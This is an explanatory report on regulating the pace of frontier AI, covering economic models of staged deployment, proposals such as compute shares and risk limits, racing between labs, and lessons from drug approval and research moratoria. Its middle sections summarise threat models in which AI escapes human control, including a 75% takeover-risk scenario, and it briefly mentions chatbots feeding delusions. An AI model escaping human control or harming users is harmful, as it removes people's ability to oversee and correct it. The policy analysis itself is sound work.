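*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. It calls them learning by waiting, where information comes with time alone, and learning by doing, where it comes only from using the technology at greater scale. Earlier models of regulation usually allowed for one or the other. The paper classes Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting, and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans on the best rate of AI adoption as one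 of learning by doing.

When society learns by waiting, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly at first. In the example, suppose the technology has a 90% chance of being good, so that full deployment is worth 6 a period, and that it becomes more powerful in the second period.

| Growth in the technology's power | Deploy fully at once | Wait for a period |
|---|---|---|
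| None | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 |
| Benefits and damage both triple | 6 + 18 = 24 | 27 |
| Only the benefits triple | 6 + 24 = 30 | 27 |

Waiting gives up the technology's benefits in the first period, when it is still weak and those benefits are small, but protects society from being stuck with a bad technology in the second, when that would be much worse. In this example, waiting is better if the technology's power more than doubles between periods. But as the last row shows, this holds only if the damage grows too. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, where a more capable model could do more harm, but less so for a chatbot that defames someone.

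If society can learn about a technology only by using it, a ban postpones both the benefits and the evidence that could justify lifting the ban. In the example, the best policy is then the smallest trial large enough to reveal the truth. Any trial of at least that size beats waiting, but the smallest does the least lasting damage. Clinical trials of drugs follow the same principle.

AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangers before release, while others, such as chatbots feeding delusions, appear only in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for side effects that appear only after enough years of use at a large enough scale, and for new evidence that changes the meaning of earlier results. Leaded petrol had such a side effect, and AI's effect on how children learn may be another. Neither a long wait before release nor a year of mass use would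 reveal much about an effect of this kind.

### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when a company knows more than the regulator and wants to take more risk. In their model, the company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns about the technology by using it and as time passes. It gains disproportionately compared with society if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

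The regulator could tax the technology, set a permanent cap, or use some complicated combination of the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows at that point. It charges no tax below the cap. For example, it might allow a company to serve 20% of a market in the first year. Good evidence could raise the cap to 60% in the second year, while bad evidence would leave it at 20%. The cap never falls, because the model assumes that scaling is irreversible.

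Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case for society than the adaptive speed limit. The regulator doesn't know what a company has learned privately, or how far the company's interests differ from society's, and a policy's worst case is the combination of the two that produces the worst result for society. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the limit does as well as direct control could. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the limit. This can only help if the company is more willing than society to take risks, because it will then slow down only when slowing is also good for society.

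The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A company that expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back now to influence them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case outcome, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to switch later. The proof requires a finite number of possible scales.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has only one company, which obeys the cap, and a regulator that wants what is best for society and can judge the odds. It assumes that deployment cannot be scaled back, which fits open-weight models better than a chatbot that its developer can switch off. It also assumes that the company never gains from a technology that harms society overall, although the sellers of leaded petrol did. A company like that would always deploy up to the cap, so society would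 get no benefit from its private knowledge and would depend entirely on the regulator's.

An adaptive cap also needs a regulator that reacts quickly, but the case for pacing rests on the premise that democracies react slowly. In the first example, the 20% trial was worth 7.2 because society acted on the result. If nobody acts, the trial is worth 2.4 if the limit expires and 0.8 if it stays in place. Both are worse than deploying fully at once, which is worth 4. A legislature that wanted an adaptive cap would probably have to give up some control by letting an agency adjust it, and the agency would have to be much faster than OSHA.

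Waiting can be valuable even if nobody learns anything, because people can use the time to make a technology less harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become a good one while governments write laws or researchers improve safety. In the original example, suppose that a period of preparation has a 50% chance of fixing a bad technology. The chance that the technology is good then rises from 80% to 90%, and waiting becomes worth 6 even though nobody learns anything.

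*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a similar race in the economy, in which AI causes a crisis if it replaces workers much faster than institutions adapt and new kinds of work appear. Chen presents this as a stress test rather than a forecast.

Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful models, which had not caused significant harm. They also do not claim that AI needs a speed limit now. Their account is a fair description of learning by doing, but nobody could have known in 2023 how continuing without a pause would turn out, so the good outcome does not show that it was wise.

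### Four proposals for pacing frontier AI

A regulator of frontier AI would face several companies, as well as foreign rivals it could not control. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government. The group forecasts AI progress and worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control. All four options would regulate the development of new models by limiting how companies use their computing power or existing models.

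| Option | Example | Weakness the group acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | People would still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data in advance |
| Minimum shares | 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for published safety research | Slows progress mostly at the early, less dangerous stage |
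| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that are at least nine months old to help build new ones | Auditors must judge which work counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company must stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month | Assessors' estimates are subjective, and companies will put pressure on them |

The group would start with the simplest measures and work towards the risk limit, choosing either the second or the third option on the way. It would require companies to publish their safety research because it doubts a regulator could tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that disguised capability work as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors.

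The third option has an unusual advantage for democratic institutions. A company would probably release a model to the public before using it to build the next one, so officials and outside researchers could see what the model does while they could still influence its successor. Today, a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside tries it.

The group considers a risk limit the best of the four because it slows a company only when slowing reduces the danger. A company that found a safer but less efficient way to build AI would have a reason to use it. But a government could use vague risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a fixed rule about computing power.

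The group's worked example of the risk limit covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. With a risk limit, the chance falls to about 40%. The limit cannot be much stricter, because the group thinks China would need only about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

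These figures are the group's judgements, given "for the sake of example". The group says it is highly uncertain, and it spent less than a week on the proposals. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be a good idea today, but they all support trying a moderate form now, to learn how to do it, and making it strict by the time AI can automate coding. Their median estimates for when AI will be able to do this range from 2027 to 2030.

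### Testing a risk limit against a deadline

Under the proposal, danger would stay below a set level and the delay would be short enough to keep a rival from overtaking. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a government could achieve both. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks and the one-year delay from the AI Futures Project's example, so the results show what those judgements imply.

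Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a probability P of about 11%. The 75% in the example corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Part of the hazard accumulates every month that a dangerous model is in operation. The rest comes from each step to a more capable model, regardless of how long the step takes.

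Safety research reduces both parts. The question is whether it can do so fast enough:

1. Gan's risk ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies together, or 1.6% a month each. Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57.
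3. Each halving would take just over 2.9 months if a company spent all its computing power on safety, so the work would need at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30.

The 17.2 months fit into 30, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises. Even that threshold is optimistic, because a company that spends everything on safety makes no progress on its next model.

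Gan then describes a policy that does work under somewhat better conditions. For the first year, the company stops improving its models, stops serving customers and puts everything into safety research. The scenario assumes that the company's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples over the year. The company can then follow its original development path exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

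This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The hardest part is the first 30 months, when they receive no services at all. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during this time, but it is unclear how a company without customers would pay for it. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of safety work also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

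The 8% risk of catastrophe depends on the particular way the company uses its time. A company could stay just under the ceiling for all 30 months and still run a 77% risk.

The results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's illustrative guess that a risk limit would cut the danger from 75% to 40%. The 75% is far above most estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10%, and that one forecasting group put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. If the starting risk and the limit were both lower by the same proportion, safety research would need to be just as productive, but people who think the risk is small would have less reason to accept the cost.

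If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe, because a slower company takes the same steps but spends more months operating each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and requiring the use of older models for AI research would raise it by about 17. A pause at the start could still reduce the risk, but only because the company would have more computing power when it resumed and would pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

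Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ on when to slow down. The group most wants extra time late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI could help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better because what researchers learn protects every later model. A pause in the last two months or so would usually do more harm than good, since the company would be waiting with a very dangerous model already running. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless, the best time for a year-long pause is instead a little over nine months into the process.

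In Gan's model, delay reduces risk because it gives safety researchers, not legislators or voters, more time. A year of congressional hearings would therefore reduce risk only if the hearings made AI systems safer.

### Why each racer speeds up

Gan's test treats the rival as a fixed deadline. But rivals respond to one another, which is the main reason to doubt that companies will slow down by themselves.

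In this example, two equally good AI labs compete for a market worth 100. If both go slowly, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both labs. The chance is 30% if one races and 50% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that races alone wins the market 90% of the time, and each lab has an even chance if both choose the same speed. The table gives the expected payoff to one of the labs.

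| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Lab races | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |

Racing has a higher expected payoff for each lab whatever its rival does, so both race and expect 25 each, although they would have expected 45 each if both had gone slowly. This can happen even when both labs fully understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful.

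A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates two causes of the race between labs. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each can win customers from the others by arriving first. Gan calculates how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard, H, for a lab to accept the delay.

| Situation with three labs | Reduction in H needed to accept another month | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
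|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.0025 | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate decisions, no prize for speed | 0.0075 | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate decisions, with the prize | 0.083 | 18 months | 75% |

A racing lab thus wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as it would under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize for arriving first. Gan did not observe how much labs value that prize, but assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into building better models and calculated how strong the contest must be to produce that behaviour. The bottom row is therefore an input, and the table cannot prove that real labs race for this reason. The share of the gap in catastrophe risk that the prize explains also depends on the order of the steps. Removing the prize first closes about 91% of the gap, but the prize explains only 39% if each lab is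 first made to count all the danger from its own research.

The common rule in the table is close to a halt, with 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. It would take almost six years, much longer than the one year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could spare. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% risk. In Gan's other paper, which uses the same scenario and the same year of delay, moving almost all the computing power into safety research cuts the risk to 2% if that research is as productive as Gan assumes. In these models, how labs use a delay matters at least as much as how long it lasts.

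Safety requirements that do not limit speed reduce risk less than one might expect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because labs would respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will slow the race. A lab that slowed down alone would also achieve much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would slow down only partly, if at all.

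The number of competitors matters too. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period lasts about 28 months with two labs, 18 with three and less than 15 with four. This is awkward for competition law, which normally treats more rivals as better, and it gives some support to the exemption that Amodei wants and Khan opposes. But a cartel could use the same exemption to raise prices, and Gan's model would not count the harm to the public because its common rule maximises only the labs' combined profits.

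Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's work would make every lab's models more dangerous, including its own. Labs would have to share everything at once, since even a short delay would restore some of the advantage of being first. Foreign rivals could read the research too. Gan models only the loss of human control, so the calculation also leaves out criminals who might use what the labs published.

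### When rivals might restrain themselves

Even selfish companies need not race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can develop AI. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is.

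If the risk is low, the labs race, as in the payoff table. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% if one lab races and 80% if both do. A lab expects 45 from going slowly and 36 from racing if its rival is slow, but 4 from going slowly and 10 from racing if its rival races. Each lab will therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If the risk when both race rises to 95%, racing against a racing rival yields only 2.5, less than the 4 from going slowly, so going slowly is better whatever the rival does.

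The intermediate case is the most promising for voluntary agreements, because neither lab has to act against its own interest and a credible promise could be enough to move both from racing to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and when firms are more patient.

Secrecy makes it harder for labs to maintain mutual restraint. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so its rival cannot tell straight away that it has sped up. The longer this lag, the bigger the lead the lab can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint breaks down once the lag is too long. Laws that require companies to disclose what their internal models can do might therefore slow the race without directly restricting how fast companies develop AI.

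The firms in this model care only about losing their own profits, so a risk too small to make them slow down could still be far larger than voters would accept, since voters have more to lose than the value of two companies. Companies may also misjudge the risk or disagree about it, and a lab that thinks the danger is low will race even if its rival is right that the danger is high.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to the United States and China. An agreement between countries could provide much more time than the one year the AI Futures Project thinks America could take alone. Both sides could stop building more capable models while continuing safety research, so neither would fall behind. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power would keep growing during such a pause. A country that secretly resumed development could therefore reach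 the agreed limit faster in the fifth year than in the first, leaving inspectors less and less time to catch it.

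## Staged approval and moratoria in medicine, genetics and farming

Economic models rely on assumptions about how much a society learns and loses by waiting. Drug regulation provides some real figures, because American companies have had to test new drugs in stages since the 1960s. Scientists and governments have also temporarily halted a few kinds of research or farming, with very different results.

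### Drug trials as staged deployment

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the consent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug on people, usually in three phases. Phase 1 involves perhaps 20 to 100 volunteers and is mainly meant to find side effects and a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. If the FDA approves the drug based on the results, doctors can prescribe it, and the agency keeps collecting reports of side effects.

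The number of patients limits what each phase can reveal. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once among 3,000 patients is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%. A single case also proves little when the problem is something like a heart attack, which some patients would have had anyway.

Some learning therefore has to happen after release, and it can be quick if someone is monitoring for problems. In April 2021, American health agencies learned of six cases of a dangerous blood clot among about 6.8 million people who had received the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. The clots were too rare for a trial of ordinary size to find. The agencies paused the vaccine, told doctors how to recognise and treat the clots, and allowed its use again ten days later with a warning.

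Staged drug approval is less gradual than it sounds. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman complained that American drug law offers an all-or-nothing choice, because once the FDA approves a drug it has almost no control over how doctors use it. A drug can go from a few thousand closely watched patients to millions. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose would add more steps at this point.

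### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Hardly anyone supervised the tests on patients that came before this submission.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly rejected the evidence for it. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research, and doctors did not have to tell patients that the drugs were experimental. According to Seidman, about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to some 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported to be pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these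 tablets early in pregnancy.

This limited release exposed patients to the danger but produced little evidence about it, because few of the doctors were running careful studies.

Congress changed the drug law in 1962. Companies now had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could stop the tests. The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug worked, and the agency's silence no longer counted as approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about companies charging high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed the law without the thalidomide scandal, which was about safety rather than effectiveness.

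Meeting the new requirements took far more work. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### How many drugs did the law prevent?

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the new law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

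According to Seidman's summary, he then estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

This method's weakness is that it counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's equation covers the demand for drugs but leaves out what might have made them harder to develop. For example, researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, and better science may have led companies to run more expensive safety tests even if nobody required them. Thalidomide itself probably made doctors and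 companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the entire FDA staff had been away for a couple of years.

FDA officials also argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant, but Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. Drugs introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5%.

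A comparison with Britain helps to separate the law's effect from worldwide trends. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, according to figures Peltzman cites. That is a fall of 54% relative to Britain, while his equation implies a fall of 66% for the same years. Britain is an imperfect control, because it set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA. Both would have reduced the number of new British drugs, so the true effect of the American law could be larger than 54%. The law probably prevented many drugs from reaching patients, even if Peltzman was wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

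His 1973 paper leaves out safety, which was the public's main worry. In a longer study, he tried to account for it by comparing the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying important new treatments. But nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented or which treatments companies would otherwise have developed, and any evaluation of a slowdown has the same problem.

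### Faster reviews and deadlines

By the late 1980s, critics of the FDA usually complained that it took too long to approve good drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

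The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the first two fee laws brought patients and companies a combined net gain of $14–31 billion, which they considered equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. They calculated that faster reviews caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, even assuming they were responsible for all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew.

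That second figure depends on reports that doctors, patients and companies choose to send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks, the reports included 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues (2005) instead compared the medical records of patients in California who had taken different painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died, the rate Graham's team used, and those who died each lost the 16.2 years of life that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the total loss would be at least 627,000 years, twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster reviews.

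A senior FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. The FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review, in which case the deadlines were not to blame. Still, the comparison shows how much a single widely used drug can change the assessment of years of faster approvals.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given the FDA's strongest warning. They first reported a rate of 14% for the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*).

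Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result, which covers 1993 to 2005. About 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (15%) had serious problems, compared with about 11 of the 226 others (5%). If four of those 13 had no serious problem, the gap between the two rates would shrink by almost half, which explains why the two sides argued so hard about individual warnings.

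The drugs approved near a deadline may also have been harder cases from the start. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to allow for this by matching similar drugs, and still found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. They suggest that reviewers short of time neglect the final steps, such as deciding what the label should say about risks. Missing a deadline gets an agency into trouble at once, while the consequences of a bad approval may take years to appear.

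FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli doubted the link between deadlines and safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they corrected what they considered clear errors in the data and added other factors that might explain the results. The link was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, had already argued in 2008, according to CTV News, that the agency can always refuse to approve a drug if it has doubts about safety.

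It is still unclear whether the deadlines harmed patients. If an AI regulator has to work to a deadline, its staff's ability to say no when time runs out probably matters most. Default rules of the kind Kornbluh proposes would take effect if the regulator did nothing, whereas under the 1938 drug law the company gained from the agency's inaction.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites an estimate that less than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 later left the market. This low rate might mean that the reviews work well, or that they are too strict and keep out useful drugs along with dangerous ones.

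### The first medical device of its kind

Being first can be a disadvantage when a regulator has no experience with a product. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk medical device of each type with those for later ones. Approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first device, which implies about 28 months, compared with about 21 for a later one. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that this delay cost $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market.

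Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell when the FDA published clear guidelines on what evidence it wanted, so much of the delay seems to have come from regulators and companies working out what the test should be. A new AI regulator would face this problem with its first models, and publishing its tests in advance might save months without making them easier to pass.

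Regulators can also relax their rules as they gain experience. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares established types of medical device for which the FDA had eased its requirements with types for which it had not. After the change, companies produced more and better inventions, new firms entered the market and the prices of the related medical procedures fell. A Cato Institute brief on the study, published under the same title, adds that deregulation can make devices safer. Liability is one possible reason. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's strictest form of approval protects device makers from many lawsuits, so companies that no longer need this approval have more reason to worry about being sued.

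This study has a proper comparison group, unlike most research on approval. But the FDA probably chose to relax the rules for devices it already understood, so the results support loosening controls after gaining experience. They don't show that the first devices should have gone on sale without a review.

### Three moratoria

Staged approval lets a technology spread slowly, while a moratorium stops it until somebody meets a condition. The table compares three.

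| | Recombinant DNA | New GM crops in the EU | Gain-of-function research in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1974 | October 1998 | October 2014 |
| Who stopped it | Scientists, voluntarily | Enough national governments to block approvals | The federal government, by withholding money |
| Who could carry on | Any laboratory that ignored the request | Farmers outside the EU | Privately funded and foreign laboratories |
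| What ended it | Safety rules for experiments, 1975–76 | Laws on labelling and tracing, 2003–04 | A new review process, December 2017 |

#### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques combine genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists worried that these techniques might spread antibiotic resistance or put cancer-causing genes into common bacteria. In an open letter, they asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and most complied.

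The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California recommended that most of the work go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into official guidelines in June 1976.

Very few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and most depended on public money. An earlier attempt at restraint in physics had been less successful. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Leo Szilard asked his fellow physicists in 1939 to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit. Some journals later agreed to hold papers back, but the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the scarcity and took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible.

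Most of the useful evidence on recombinant DNA came after research had resumed. In 1977, infectious disease experts concluded that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. Nobody is known to have fallen ill because of the technique.

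James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the restrictions were a mistake. He had a point about the delays, since some researchers had to wait for special laboratories to do work that turned out to be harmless. But the original halt was short and was followed by rules that NIH could change without a new law.

The public had little part in this until the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing on the evening NIH announced its guidelines. The city then set up a review board. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board held public meetings twice a week that autumn. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to people outside the field. The city might have banned the research if the board had failed to agree on acceptable rules. The resulting ordinance went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring regular laboratory inspections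 and a biohazards committee.

Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so a few months of local debate did not drive the industry away. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building trust, but the presence of Harvard and MIT is at least as likely an explanation for the industry's growth there.

#### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though no law imposed a halt. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU passed those rules in 2003. They took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import.

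Britain used part of this time to test how GM crops affected weeds and insects. Companies agreed not to grow GM crops commercially while researchers studied types that could survive strong weedkillers. On about 60 farms for each crop, they planted half of a field with the GM variety and half with an ordinary one. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and insects among the GM beet and spring oilseed rape, but more among the GM maize. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used on each crop, not from the genetic modification.

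While the EU postponed its own deployment of GM crops, it was also learning from countries that already grew them. By 2004, GM varieties covered about 85% of American soybean fields.

Yet better knowledge did not bring agreement. After 2004, national governments remained split over new approvals, and the Commission had to decide alone. In 2015 the EU let each country ban growing GM crops on its own territory, and more than half did so in all or part of it. Many opponents cared about how large seed companies would change farming, and counting weeds and insects could not settle that question. The labelling rules did at least let shoppers choose for themselves.

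American officials claimed that the halt was also costing farmers about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" but did not decide whether GM food was safe.

#### Gain-of-function research

Some gain-of-function research makes a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study it. In 2011, experiments that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets caused an uproar, and flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly.

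During the pause, the government had an official advisory board examine the policy, the National Academies hold two public meetings, and a consulting firm compare the risks and benefits in a report of about a thousand pages. The firm's estimates were uncertain because there was little good data on how often laboratories have accidents. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small part of this research needed extra scrutiny.

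The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. This was a clear end condition, but by 2021 the reviewers had considered only three projects. The definition of the research covered by the pause was also open to dispute. In 2016, NIH decided that the pause did not cover work it was funding on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. Critics later attacked that decision.

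About 20 projects had to stop at first, though NIH soon exempted some, including work to develop mice for studying MERS. Laboratories abroad or with private funding could continue. The dispute was still unresolved in May 2025, more than seven years after the first pause ended, when President Trump ordered another pause and told officials to write a new policy.

### When delay was useful

The recombinant DNA halt probably achieved the most relative to how much it delayed research. It addressed a narrow question that scientists could investigate in a laboratory, whether particular experiments could create dangerous organisms. NIH was responsible for the rules and could change them as evidence came in. The halt ended when most scientists accepted a set of precautions, and the people who had to cooperate were few enough to meet in one place.

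The pause on gain-of-function research had a responsible body and an end condition, but it covered only federally funded research, and nobody had good data on the main question. In the GM dispute, the EU met the stated condition, but many governments had objections besides labelling. The IVF case suggests that a halt may be unnecessary if a voluntary body can supervise a technology while legislators debate.

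These are only three moratoria, and they differ in many other ways. None has a control group, so nobody can know, for example, how recombinant DNA research would have gone without the Berg letter. Recombinant DNA also turned out to be safer than scientists had feared, which makes the precautions look successful whether or not they prevented anything. The features that accompanied useful delay are therefore plausible but unproven conditions for it.

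AI has some of these features. Whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon is a fairly well-defined question, and under the aviation-style testing that Amodei proposes, qualified outsiders would examine it. A short pause is much less suited to finding out how years of using chatbots will affect children's education. More evidence may also fail to settle disagreements about who should control AI, as it failed to settle Europe's split over GM crops.

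Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so in this respect AI resembles recombinant DNA in 1974. But those companies are competing for an enormous market, while most of Berg's colleagues were university scientists with little money at stake. Open-weight models also bring in many more actors.

The United States has no agency that can approve or refuse AI models as the FDA does drugs, so a moratorium like the one Sanders and Casar propose would have to begin with hiring staff and deciding what to test. The pause on recombinant DNA could be short partly because NIH already existed, employed scientists who understood the work, and funded much of the research it was about to regulate.

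## Staged releases and pauses of AI systems since 2019

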